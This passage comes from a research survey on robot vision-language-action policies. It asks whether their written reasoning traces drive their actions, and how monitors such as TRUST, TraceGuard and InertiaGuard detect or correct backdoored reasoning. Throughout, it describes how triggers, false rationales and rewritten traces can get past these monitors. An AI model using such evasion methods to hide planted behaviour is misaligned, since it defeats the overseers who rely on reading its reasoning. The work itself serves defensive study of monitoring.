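$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{trace}} - s_{\text{instruction}}}{s_{\text{trace}} + s_{\text{instruction}}},$$

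where $s$ measures how similar two movements are. A score of 1 means that the robot followed the trace, and −1 means that it followed the instruction. GraspVLA averaged 0.53, while the other two averaged close to zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that trace and instruction have roughly equal influence in those models. A score near zero can also come from a robot that does neither task properly, however, so the evidence for an even balance is weaker than the evidence for GraspVLA's reliance on its trace.

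In the model whose actions depend most on its reasoning trace, the trace also conveys the least in words. A monitor can't tell from four coordinates whether the robot is reaching for the apple or the knife unless it also has the image.

### Decisions in words and paths in numbers

How much a wrong reasoning trace affects a driving model may depend on what the model has to produce, which would help reconcile two studies that seem to contradict each other. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a wrong trace ruined a model's decisions. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found that a wrong trace made almost no difference.

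| Model and output | Measure | Normal trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, choice of turn | F1 score, higher is better | 72.14% | 11.84% (unrelated text), 16.80% (directions reversed) |
| Lin, path to a target | Average error, lower is better | 1.83 m | 2.00 m (unrelated text), 1.88 m (directions reversed) |
| Song, path over three seconds | Planning score, higher is better | 92.56 | 92.39 (contradictory manoeuvre) |

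The wrong trace did severe damage only where the output was a decision in words. In that task, a car in an underground car park has to choose a direction based on signs and road markings. The training traces end with a sentence such as "the navigation decision is to turn right", and the answer that follows repeats it, so the model may have learned largely to copy its own last sentence. It couldn't do the same for the paths, because they consist of coordinates, which the traces don't contain.

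Lin and colleagues also measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer fell when they blanked out the trace. The average log-probability fell by 1.81 for the choice of turn, roughly a sixfold drop in probability, and by 0.09 for the path, a drop of less than a tenth.

A model can follow written reasoning that it doesn't need. When Lin and colleagues trained the same model without traces, it chose turns slightly better, scoring 73.49%. Traces had helped an earlier, weaker version, which scored 68.89% with them and 63.73% without. The stronger model could work out the turn from the image, but it had learned to write its reasoning first, so a wrong sentence still made it choose the wrong turn.

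This led the team to reverse the order, so that the model decides first and explains afterwards. The score for choosing turns rose to 74.50%. When they trained OpenVLA on 90 LIBERO tasks, the success rate was 62.0% without traces, 67.1% with the trace before the action and 69.2% with the trace after it. In the reversed design, the policy has the form $\pi(a \mid o)\,\pi(z \mid a, o)$, so the trace can't influence the action it explains. It may still describe that action accurately, but the design doesn't ensure that it does. Developers who care mainly about performance therefore have a reason to choose a design in which the trace has no effect on the action.

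Images and written reasoning were nearly irrelevant to the model that Song and colleagues studied, because its input also included a written record of the car's speed, recent positions and route. A version trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92, slightly better than the full model, while a version with images and reasoning but without the record scored 54.56. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was doing, so extending its recent motion is usually good enough. As on LIBERO-Long, an easier cue was enough to determine the answer. Further training with reinforcement learning didn't make the model rely on its reasoning either.

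Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path changed direction with it. In every output they inspected by hand, the reasoning in the trace still correctly supported one direction while the path went the other way. A monitor that read only the text would have found nothing wrong, but one that compared the text with the path would have caught the contradiction.

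### Cutting the reasoning short

Another way to measure dependence is to interrupt the model before it has finished writing. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, did this with a robot-arm policy that restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask, chooses a movement and lists the visible objects before it acts. Let $A$ be the action after the full trace and $A_i$ the action that the model produces if forced to act after only $i$ steps of reasoning. Their measure is

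$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions. A large value means that the remaining steps would have changed the action, which Duan and colleagues take as a sign of faithful reasoning.

The value was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning, which means the model would have done nearly the same thing without it. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they built the policy on OpenVLA, which had already learned to act without written reasoning.

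That result also raises a doubt about the measure. If the reasoning supplied information that the action needed, the gap should be largest with no reasoning and shrink as the trace grew. The small gap with no reasoning suggests that some of the larger gaps later in the trace come from the interruption itself, since the model was never trained to act on a partial trace. The measure therefore shows that text can disturb an action, but not necessarily that the action relies on it.

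Duan and colleagues developed the measure to check a faster way of running the policy. In their quickest version, the robot acts on slightly old reasoning while it generates new reasoning in the background. The time per step fell from about 5.0 seconds to 0.7, and average success on LIBERO was 77.5%, compared with 70.3% for the original. The early-action gaps were generally smaller, so text and action were less closely linked even though performance did not drop. This version is also harder to monitor because the text may describe a moment that has already passed.

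Text also changes much more slowly than movement. In 1,110 recorded episodes, Duan and colleagues found that only 8.4% of the written plan changed from one time step to the next. The same plan therefore accompanies many different movements, so something else must account for their differences. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) raise this as a general objection to reasoning in words. They argue that one sentence can cover many action chunks, so it is only weakly tied to the action needed now.

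They built a policy that reasons in lists of numbers and never turns them into words, so a trace monitor would have nothing to read. On two real robots, it improved the average subtask success rate by 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5. They didn't overwrite any text to test whether the reasoning drives the action.

### What carries over to a backdoored policy

How much a robot's actions depend on its reasoning trace varies with the model, the task and the kind of statement. A sentence that names an object or a direction can redirect the robot, especially when the scene leaves several choices open. It has much less influence over the exact path, and on some tasks the robot would behave almost identically whatever it had written. A developer who wants to rely on a trace monitor would have to overwrite the monitored model's traces on the tasks it will perform and measure how its actions change.

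None of the policies in these experiments had a backdoor, so the results show how far a policy's actions can diverge from its written reasoning when nobody has tried to make them diverge. An attacker who trains the policy can try to cause this, for instance by teaching it to follow its reasoning in ordinary scenes and ignore it when a trigger is in view. A test that overwrote the reasoning only in ordinary scenes would then find that the reasoning drives the action, but would not check whether it still does when the trigger appears.

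## Monitoring and correcting the reasoning while the robot runs

While a robot runs, an overseer can judge whether its reasoning trace is right, rewrite the trace before the robot acts, or check whether the robot's actions match the trace. Each of these can fail even when the others work. Rewriting a bad trace doesn't help if the text has no effect on how the arm moves, and checking that the actions match the trace won't catch a plan that was wrong from the start.

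### Correction by a person

In an early test, a person judged the robot's reasoning. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a version of OpenVLA to write a plan, the current step and the positions of objects before each action. On some of their hardest tasks for a real WidowX arm, such as picking up an object that was missing from the training data, the policy succeeded 32% of the time. The team then let a person interrupt each run once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to reflect the remark, and the robot kept the new reasoning for five steps, which raised the success rate to 80%.

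Such remarks helped the original OpenVLA and Google's RT-2-X less. These models write no trace, so ChatGPT worked the remarks into their instructions instead. The difference suggests that editing a trace can give a person more control than editing the instruction. But the person had to notice a problem before speaking up, and with a backdoored robot the first visible sign may be the wrong movement. Zawalski and colleagues warn that their model could state one plan and carry out another, although its traces often matched its actions closely.

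### Scoring and steering unfinished traces

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automates both the judging and the rewriting of reasoning with a system called TRUST. The paper distinguishes two properties of a reasoning VLA. *Correctability* is whether a monitor can detect unreliable reasoning and improve it as the model writes. *Actionability* is whether correcting the reasoning meaningfully changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction.

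TRUST relies on a *value model*, a separate network that reads the policy's observation $o$ and the first $t$ tokens of its trace, $r_{\le t}$. It estimates

$$V(o, r_{\le t}) = \Pr(\text{the finished trace will be correct} \mid o, r_{\le t}).$$

To train the value model, the team had the policy write six traces for each scene and kept only the scenes where the traces contradicted each other. A vision-language model then labelled a trace correct only if the images supported its claims and the behaviour it proposed suited the scene. The value model learned to predict this label from every point in the trace, so it can raise an alarm before the policy finishes writing.

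TRUST flags a trace when $V$ falls below a threshold $\delta$, which the team set on separate validation data. It then steers the next token. It takes the ten tokens that the policy considers most probable and changes their probabilities to

$$\pi_{\text{TRUST}}(w) \propto \pi(w)\, \exp\big(\beta\,(g(w) - \bar g)\big).$$

Here $\pi(w)$ is the policy's own probability for token $w$, $g(w)$ is the value model's estimate of the log-odds that the trace will end up correct if $w$ comes next, $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ over the ten tokens, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering.

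As a simplified example, suppose the policy gives "accelerate" a probability of 80% and "decelerate" 20%. The value model estimates a 47.5% chance that "accelerate" leads to a correct trace and a 52.5% chance that "decelerate" does. With $\beta = 15$, the value used for driving, the probability of "decelerate" rises from 20% to 83%. A small difference in the value model's estimates can therefore outweigh a large difference in the policy's probabilities. But TRUST can't pick a token outside the top ten, so it couldn't restore the right word if a backdoor had made that word very improbable.

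### Better reasoning and fewer collisions

The first test used Alpamayo 1.5, a reasoning model for driving. On 730 new traces, TRUST agreed with the judge 88.9% of the time. It flagged 86.4% of the incorrect traces and 10.3% of the correct ones. That false alarm rate would be far too high for an alarm that stopped the car. If false alarms were independent, ten correct traces would have about a 66% chance of triggering at least one stop. TRUST only rewrites the text, so a false alarm does less harm.

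Steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. It fixed 76.1% of the incorrect traces but made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. A simpler method, which has the policy write four traces and keeps the one the value model scores highest, reached 85.9%. It fixed fewer traces because it has no correct trace to choose when all four are wrong. The figures depend on the judge. When a different model judged 100 of the scenes, the share of correct traces rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, and TRUST caught 71.2% of the incorrect ones.

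The team then tested the car on 888 simulated driving clips. In 300 of them, the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the reference path, and on this hard subset TRUST reduced collisions by 30.4%. The table shows the number of clips with a collision, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Clips | No steering | Best of four traces | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hard clips | 46 | 46 | 32 |
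| Other 588 clips | 98 | 99 | 104 |
| All 888 clips | 144 | 145 | 136 |

Collisions fell on the hard clips but rose slightly on the others, and the overall drop from 144 to 136 is small and could be chance. The hard clips were also picked because the unsteered car did badly on them, which favours any alternative, since a second unsteered run would probably do better on some of them too. The best-of-four method had the same advantage but didn't reduce collisions, so selection alone probably doesn't explain TRUST's result on the hard clips.

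Some evidence suggests that the car acted on the corrected text. On the hard clips, steering raised the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed the car lost just after such statements nearly tripled, which is about 27% more slowing per statement. In one scene, the model had planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When the team replaced this trace with a correct one, the car planned to stop, and the error in its path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

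TRUST increases the time Alpamayo 1.5 needs for each decision by about 81%, to 2.27 seconds. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 32 metres in that time.

### Better reasoning and the same task success

The second test used DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm policy whose traces Trinh and colleagues had overwritten. TRUST again worked well as a monitor, agreeing with the judge on 85.4% of traces. Steering raised accuracy from 69.3% to 90.2% for claims about whether the gripper was holding something, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for claims about what to do next. But task success barely changed over 1,509 rollouts on LIBERO-Plus, going from 78.86% to 78.26%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

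Karnik and colleagues compared the intentions in the reasoning traces with the gripper's movements. When a trace included an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved that way during the next action chunk in only 9.0% of cases without steering and 14.0% with it. In about 76% of cases they hardly moved. This measure probably exaggerates the problem, because a trace can include "grasp the bowl" while the arm is still on its way there. The mismatch is harder to explain this way for release statements. Without steering, the gripper opened after 8.7% of them and closed further after 23.7%.

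The researchers also replaced the traces outright in 100 rollouts. The policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own traces, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace at all. These differences are within the margin of error, which is wide enough that the test could have missed an effect of several points. The edits changed the gripper command in 19% to 27% of the affected action chunks, so the text had some influence on the movement, but not in the direction its meaning called for.

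Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding by Trinh and colleagues that object names in the trace can redirect this same model comes from which words were changed. TRUST improved claims about the grasp and the next action. Steering did not improve object names, which were already right in 94.4% of traces. Trinh and colleagues had earlier found that swapping object names did more damage than shuffling the trace's sentences, reversing its direction words or replacing its tokens at random. TRUST therefore mostly repaired parts of the trace that DeepThinkVLA makes little use of.

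The tasks differed as well. Trinh and colleagues saw their largest effects on LIBERO-Goal, where the task can be identified only from text, and their correct trace helped a policy that had a wrong instruction. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact and tested on all four suites. These differences don't fully reconcile the results. When Karnik and colleagues changed the object names, success went from 86% to 87%, and the margin of error allows a loss of at most about five points. Trinh and colleagues' data show an average loss of about eight points across the four suites. The remaining gap might be due to whether the replacement objects were on the table.

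A developer who used TRUST on this arm would get more accurate traces from a robot that fails just as often, and might therefore trust the robot more. Neither policy had a backdoor, so we don't know whether TRUST would flag a trace produced when a trigger is present. Its value model learns from the policy's ordinary traces, and an invented rule that appears only with the trigger would be unlike anything in that training data.

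### Checking the action against the plan

Wu and colleagues, in *Do What You Say*, leave the trace alone and choose actions that fit it. In their tests on familiar tasks, the plans were reliable and most failures came from the arm not carrying them out. Each time the policy writes a new step, such as "pick up the soup", their method does the following:

1. It samples ten candidate action sequences from the policy, each lasting until the policy would stop to write again.
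2. It predicts what each sequence would lead to by running it in its own copy of the simulator.
3. It shows GPT-4o the step, an image from the start of the task and images of the predicted result, and asks whether the step has succeeded. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

The table gives success rates for models trained on their largest dataset, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | π0, no reasoning | Reasoning model | Reasoning model with the check |
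|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of known skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Added or replaced objects | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |

The check helps only if at least one candidate is good. For a model trained on the smallest dataset, it made no real difference on new combinations of skills (18% without the check, 16% with it). It also can't catch a bad plan, because it judges the candidates against the plan.

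Going from one candidate to ten raised the average time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. These averages spread the time for GPT-4o queries over many steps. Each query takes 7 to 10 seconds, and a real robot would have to wait for at least one answer before starting each part of the task. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially when judging whether the gripper is holding an object or when something blocks the view.

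The largest uncertainty is how accurate the predictions would be on a real robot. In these experiments they were essentially perfect, because the copies used the same simulator as the test. Once a sequence passed, the software set every copy to that sequence's final state. In effect, the robot could try ten times and keep an attempt that worked. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real robot would use a learned world model or a digital twin, a simulated copy of its surroundings. Either would make errors, which would probably reduce the gains.

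For a backdoored policy, the predictor also has to reproduce the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a small printed patch on a kitchen counter, and the kitchen's digital twin leaves it out. The policy behaves well in the twin, so its actions pass the check. If the robot then replays those actions exactly, the patch can't change them when it comes into view halfway through, but the robot also can't react if the soup slips. If the policy instead chooses new actions from live images, the patch can set off the backdoor after the check.

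If the predictor does show the trigger, all ten candidates may follow the attacker's plan. The poisoned π0 in the toxic-box attack never completed its assigned task with the box in view, so drawing more samples would hardly have helped. A robot could raise an alarm when no candidate is acceptable, but ordinary failures would also set it off, and nobody has measured how often. The check would also miss harm done along the way, because GPT-4o sees only the start and the end.

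### Finding the step that doesn't follow

Some backdoors leave evidence in the reasoning trace. The planners in BALD and *BEAT* justified their harmful actions with invented rules, such as a traffic law about grey trash bins. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to find such steps in the traces of text-only reasoning models.

TraceGuard labels each step of a trace in order, marking it as supported if it follows from the question and the earlier steps, and unsupported otherwise. The first unsupported step is the *point of fracture*, and any step that depends on it also counts as unsupported, even if its arithmetic is correct. The detector was trained on 4,000 labelled traces, then with reinforcement learning that penalised missed backdoors more heavily than false alarms.

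The test traces had one of three faults: they applied an unauthorised rule, switched to different reasoning under a hidden condition, or reached a conclusion that the earlier steps didn't support. A verdict counted as correct only if every step label was also right. A TraceGuard model with 4 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 93.5%, while an untrained model five times its size scored between 32% and 42%. The large commercial model GPT-5.6-Terra scored at least 99.6% with instructions alone. TraceGuard's advantage is that it is small enough to run locally, which matters for a robot that can't send its traces to an outside company or wait for a reply.

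Rewriting a corrupted trace can get it past the detector. Guo and colleagues let an attacking model rewrite traces up to 20 times, showing it only the detector's final verdict after each attempt. The attack failed in 73.3% of attempts against the 4-billion-parameter detector and 62.1% against a smaller one, although both had labelled every step of the original traces correctly.

TraceGuard may also not work on robots without retraining. When trained only on common-sense questions, the same 4-billion-parameter detector scored 97.5% on those but 48.5% on symbolic puzzles. It also reads only text, so it can't check a claim like "the drawer is open" against the camera image, and a robot's trace consists largely of such claims.

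### Finding a change of mind that comes too easily

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that answer questions about images. The backdoored model begins by reasoning correctly, in one example by recognising a stop sign. When the image contains the trigger, the model then writes what looks like ordinary self-correction, such as "Wait, let me think", and switches to the attacker's answer.

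Their detector, InertiaGuard, compares how far the model's answer moves with how uncertain the model was while writing the text that moved it. After each sentence, the detector prompts the model for its current answer and records the probability of each option. For a stretch of text from point $i$ to point $j$, the *belief inertia* is

$$BI(i,j) = \sum_{t \in (i,j]} H_t - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j \,\|\, p_i).$$

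$H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$, which is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how much the answer probabilities changed from $p_i$ to $p_j$.

A consistent reasoner shouldn't be able to predict how its own answer will change. If the model was almost certain to write a sentence that would lead it to option C, its earlier answer should already have favoured C. Zhang and colleagues prove that belief inertia can't be negative if the model's answers are consistent in this sense and it always writes its most probable token. Real models only approximate these conditions, so the detector looks for unusually low values instead of any value below zero.

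For example, suppose a model moves from 97% confidence in option A to 97% confidence in option C, with 1% on each of the others. The KL divergence is about 4.4. If the change took 20 tokens with an average entropy of 0.4, the total entropy is 8 and the belief inertia is 8 − 4.4 = 3.6. If the average entropy was only 0.05, as it might be for a memorised phrase, the total is 1 and the belief inertia is −3.4.

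Honest traces also contain confident stretches, such as simple arithmetic. To avoid flagging them, InertiaGuard replaces the image with a black frame and checks which token predictions change substantially. It considers only stretches that contain at least one of these tokens, takes the lowest belief inertia among those stretches, and compares it with a threshold set on 50 clean traces.

The table compares it with two models that check the trace for a hijack. Each figure is the share of successful hijacks caught, averaged over four attacks, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean traces.

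| Detector | What it uses | Same datasets as the attacks' training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Question and trace | 56% | 10% |
| Vision-language model | Question, trace and image | 91% | 35% |
| InertiaGuard | The suspect model's token probabilities | 97% | 90% |

The text-only reader did much worse than the one that also received the image, especially on unfamiliar data. The two are different models, so the image may not explain the whole gap. InertiaGuard had the best results, but it has to run inside the system that hosts the suspect model because it needs token probabilities and reruns the trace with a blank image. It added 0.81 seconds to traces that took 4.91 seconds to generate.

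Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade their own detector. The most effective one replaced the sudden turn with six small nudges towards the wrong answer, and InertiaGuard still caught 78.4% of those hijacks. All the main tests used multiple-choice questions. A robot choosing which of four objects to pick up faces a similar choice, but the path of its hand offers no short list of options to track. Nobody has tested the method on a robot.

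InertiaGuard relies on the model's stated answer changing partway through the trace, and TraceGuard relies on the trace containing a step that doesn't follow. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that TraceGuard can't check computation that the trace leaves out or misrepresents. If a backdoor changed the arm's movement but left the trace sound, neither detector would have anything to detect.

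## Why a trigger can pass a check on the reasoning

Reading a robot's reasoning trace can't reveal a trigger that doesn't change the trace, and rewriting the trace can't correct the robot's actions if they don't depend on it. Both statements follow from the definitions, and versions of both still hold when these effects are small rather than zero.

### The most a reader of the text can detect

The limit below is a derivation, not an experimental result. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of traces in trigger-free rollouts and $Q$ the distribution in triggered rollouts, with the same mix of tasks in both. The *total variation distance* between them is

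$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |Q(z) - P(z)| = \sum_{z:\,Q(z) > P(z)} \big(Q(z) - P(z)\big).$$

The distance is 0 if the trigger makes no difference to the text, and 1 if no trace can occur both with and without the trigger. The two sums are equal because each distribution adds up to 1, so the total amount by which $Q$ exceeds $P$ on some traces must equal the total amount by which it falls below $P$ on others.

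A monitor that sees only the trace raises an alarm on trace $z$ with some probability $m(z)$ between 0 and 1. Its detection rate is $D = \sum_z Q(z)\,m(z)$ and its false alarm rate is $F = \sum_z P(z)\,m(z)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$D - F = \sum_z m(z)\big(Q(z) - P(z)\big) \le \sum_{z:\,Q(z) > P(z)} \big(Q(z) - P(z)\big) = d.$$

The inequality holds because a monitor gets the largest gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate by flagging every trace that is more common with the trigger than without it, and no others. That gap is at most $d$, however capable the monitor is.

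Suppose the distance is 0.05. This would happen if 5% of triggered rollouts contained an invented rule that never appears in normal rollouts, and the other 95% looked exactly like normal ones. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate could then detect at most 10% of triggered rollouts. If one rollout in 1,000 contains the trigger, then 100,000 rollouts would produce at most 10 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

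A robot writes many traces in one rollout, so small differences add up. If each new trace adds a distance of at most 0.05, whatever came before it, then the distance over ten traces is at most $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40. With false alarms still at 5%, the maximum detection rate rises from 10% to 45%. But the arm keeps moving while the monitor waits for more traces. DeepThinkVLA writes one trace for every ten actions, and DropVLA's gripper typically opened within about five control steps of the trigger. If someone planted that backdoor in DeepThinkVLA, the monitor would probably get only one trace between the trigger and the drop.

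The limit can also be used in reverse, to calculate a minimum distance between the traces from any monitor's results. Zhang and colleagues tested backdoored models that answer questions about images. On general-knowledge questions, a text-only monitor with its threshold set for 5% false alarms caught 74.2% of one attack's hijacks, so the distance there was at least about 0.69.

A monitor can miss most hijacks even when hijacked traces differ from clean ones. On mathematical picture questions, the same monitor caught only 4.2% to 4.4% of hijacks for three of the four attacks, no better than raising alarms at random. Yet it gave a hijacked trace a higher suspicion score than a clean one 77% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The text contained some evidence, but too few hijacked traces scored above the most suspicious clean ones. Reaching the limit on detection requires knowing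 which traces the trigger makes more common, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can only guess.

### When rewriting the trace changes nothing

This is also a derivation. Let $o^\dagger$ be an observation that contains the trigger, and suppose that the policy's action in that situation doesn't depend on its trace, so that $\pi(a \mid z, o^\dagger) = \pi(a \mid o^\dagger)$ for every trace $z$. If someone overwrites the trace with new text $\tilde z$, then

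$$\pi\big(a \mid do(z = \tilde z), o^\dagger\big) = \pi(a \mid \tilde z, o^\dagger) = \pi(a \mid o^\dagger).$$

Even if the corrected text is perfect, the robot does what it would have done without the correction, so a better corrector doesn't help.

In practice, the text may have some influence on the action. Suppose that replacing one trace with another can shift the distribution of actions by a total variation distance of at most $\eta$. Rewriting the trace can then lower the probability of the planted action by at most $\eta$. If that probability is 95% and $\eta$ is 0.05, it will still be at least 90% after the best possible rewrite.

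A large $\eta$ doesn't guarantee that correction works, because the text may affect the robot's actions in ways unrelated to what the text means. Karnik and colleagues found that swapping "grasp" and "release" in DeepThinkVLA's traces altered the gripper command in 18.8% of action chunks, while gibberish altered it in 22.2%.

*ARC* (2026) suggests one reason why traces have so little influence, based on *attention*, the weights a network uses when it combines different parts of its input. With two common kinds of written reasoning, the part of the network that produces actions attended mostly to the image and very little to the text. Training rewarded the model for writing good text and predicting good actions, but the model could do both without connecting them. When the team trained the same model on traces that describe the present state, the intended effect of the next action and the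 changes to avoid, attention to the text rose substantially.

Attention is indirect evidence, because a network can attend to a word without letting it change the action.

### Four relations between the trace and the planted behaviour

How much a check can achieve depends on what the robot writes when the trigger is present. The table's entries are inferences from the two derivations and from how each check works. "Judging" means judging the text and the instruction without the camera image.

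| What the triggered robot writes | Judging the trace | Rewriting the trace | Comparing the action with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Its ordinary trace, while the action changes | Almost useless | No effect if the action ignores the trace | Can catch a clear mismatch |
| The attacker's goal | Can catch a conflict with the instruction | Can help if the action follows the trace | Finds no mismatch |
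| A false reason for the planted action | Can catch bad logic, but not a false claim about the scene | Can help if the corrector knows the facts | Finds no mismatch |

BadVLA and GoBA plant backdoors in policies that write no text, so there is no stated reasoning to check. An owner could add a second model that describes in words what the robot seems to be doing, but its description would be an interpretation of the robot's movements and would not reveal the policy's reasons.

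**An ordinary trace and a changed action.** Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have trained text-only models whose backdoors change the output while the reasoning still looks benign. On a robot, only the consistency check, of the three, has a good chance of catching this, and its success depends on how specific the trace is. If the trace says "Carry the bowl to the plate", the check can catch a gripper that opens halfway there, but not a path that knocks a glass off the table.

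The check also works only if the policy normally does what it writes. Even without a backdoor, DeepThinkVLA's gripper seldom did, within the next action chunk, what the trace described, so a check that compared the trace with the gripper's actions would constantly raise false alarms.

An experiment on a policy without a backdoor shows that a disturbed image can ruin the action while the trace still looks acceptable. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) slightly altered DeepThinkVLA's camera images in ways computed to disrupt the policy. At one strength, task success fell from 93.0% to 55.8%. They also scored each trace, mainly by whether it named the same object as the instruction. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, this score flagged only 19% of the disturbed episodes.

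Trinh, Akhtar and Azam say the failure occurs because the disturbance shifts the plan and the action together, so the two still agree. But their score compares the trace with the instruction, not with the action, so it can't show whether the plan and action agreed. A simpler explanation is that the trace usually still named the right object while the arm failed. The trace's wording did change, and larger changes in wording tended to accompany larger changes in the action (correlation 0.44). A monitor that looked at more than object names might therefore have caught more.

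**The attacker's goal in the trace.** Suppose someone trained a reasoning version of the toxic-box robot, and it wrote "move the box to the right" when its instruction was to put soup in the basket. A consistency check between the trace and the arm's actions would find nothing wrong, because the arm does what the trace describes, but a judge that compared the trace with the instruction would catch this easily.

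Rewriting the reasoning trace might help here. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh and colleagues inserted a correct trace and recovered more than half of the success lost to a wrong instruction. But a robot with a planted goal could return to that goal whenever it wrote a new trace, so the corrector would have to intervene every time.

A simple check can miss reasoning that has been altered. In a live test of the object-name score, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam replaced the object in DeepThinkVLA's trace with a wrong one, and the check flagged 98.9% of cases. When they adapted the wrong text to the check, it flagged only 5.5%, below the 6.3% it flagged in clean runs. The adapted text still lowered task success by eight percentage points, about as much as the unadapted wrong text. They present this as a limit on checks that match object names, and a judge that assessed the meaning of the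 whole trace might do better.

A trigger can pass a check on the reasoning if the robot gives a false reason for its action. For example, a robot carrying a cup might write "the cup is now above the basket, so release it" while the cup is still above the floor. The trace is consistent with both the instruction and the action. Its only fault is a false claim about the scene, which a monitor can't check from the text alone. Foutter and colleagues therefore include a comparison with the observation among their five consistency tests. A corrector with access to the cup's true position could replace the sentence, but this would work only if the new text changed what the gripper did.

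### When the monitor also sees the image

No published study appears to have tested a trace monitor on a backdoored reasoning VLA. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is the closest, although their models answer multiple-choice questions and do not control robots. Their backdoored models write false reasons for the attacker's answer. The researchers gave one monitor only text, warned it that a hidden trigger might redirect the reasoning, and asked it whether the steps were consistent and supported the answer. A second monitor also received the image and checked whether the trace described it correctly.

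A monitor given the image caught 93.7% of hijacks by an attack called ReWire on general-knowledge questions, and a text-only monitor caught 74.2%. The two monitors were different models. On math questions about pictures, which were harder, they caught 9.1% and 4.2%. The monitor with the image probably missed so many because checking a claim about a diagram requires understanding the diagram.

The limit on detection still applies to a monitor that also sees the image, but $z$ now stands for the image and the trace together. If the trigger is visible in every triggered rollout and never appears in the others, the distance is 1, so the limit no longer constrains the monitor. The monitor could then detect triggered rollouts perfectly by looking for the trigger and ignoring the trace.

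Such a monitor is inspecting the input, so it has the weaknesses of any input filter. It has to recognise an unknown trigger, which may be an open drawer or a person in a plaid shirt, and it can't see a trigger that the robot senses through its feet. A developer can find out how much the reasoning contributes by blanking out the trace, running the monitor again and measuring how much detection drops.

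Some traces also describe what is in the image. A policy that lists the objects in view might mention a red mug when the mug is the trigger. The distance between its traces with and without the trigger would then be large, but a clean policy would mention the mug too. Researchers would have to compare a backdoored policy with a clean one in the same scenes to learn whether the trace reveals the backdoor or only the mug.

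A monitor can check the robot's written reasoning against the camera image and look for contradictions. For example, the robot might write that a cup is above the basket when the image shows it above the floor. This check doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it works only if the attack makes the robot write something false.

### Behaviour that needs written reasoning

The best argument for trace monitors is that some behaviour is too complex to carry out without written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base this argument on the design of the Transformer, the network used in nearly all large language models. As a Transformer produces each token, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers and can return to the lower layers only through the text already written. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last,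 must therefore pass through the text.

If a harmful plan needs such a chain, part of the plan's computation has to appear in the trace. In terms of the limit above, the triggered and trigger-free traces then can't be identical. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, a monitor needs the trace to contain the incriminating part in a form it can read. The paper leaves to separate tests the case where a model plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one. On a robot, that would be an ordinary trace followed by a planted action.

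In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues also argued that monitoring had failed in earlier work because models could do the tasks without written reasoning. On such tasks, the trace may only rationalise an answer the model already has. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues describe monitoring in the 2025 experiments as perfect or nearly perfect.

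Korbak and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their argument. The reasoning a model has to write out might look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all.

Many planted robot behaviours belong to that last group. OpenVLA and π0 write no reasoning trace, yet attackers have trained them to drop objects, carry away a box and perform whole sequences of movements, so those behaviours can't need written reasoning.

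Robots can also use the scene in front of them as a form of memory, which the argument about Transformers leaves out. When an arm has moved halfway to a box, the next camera image shows it there, and the policy can continue from that point. A long physical behaviour can therefore consist of many short decisions, none of which needs a long chain of thought.

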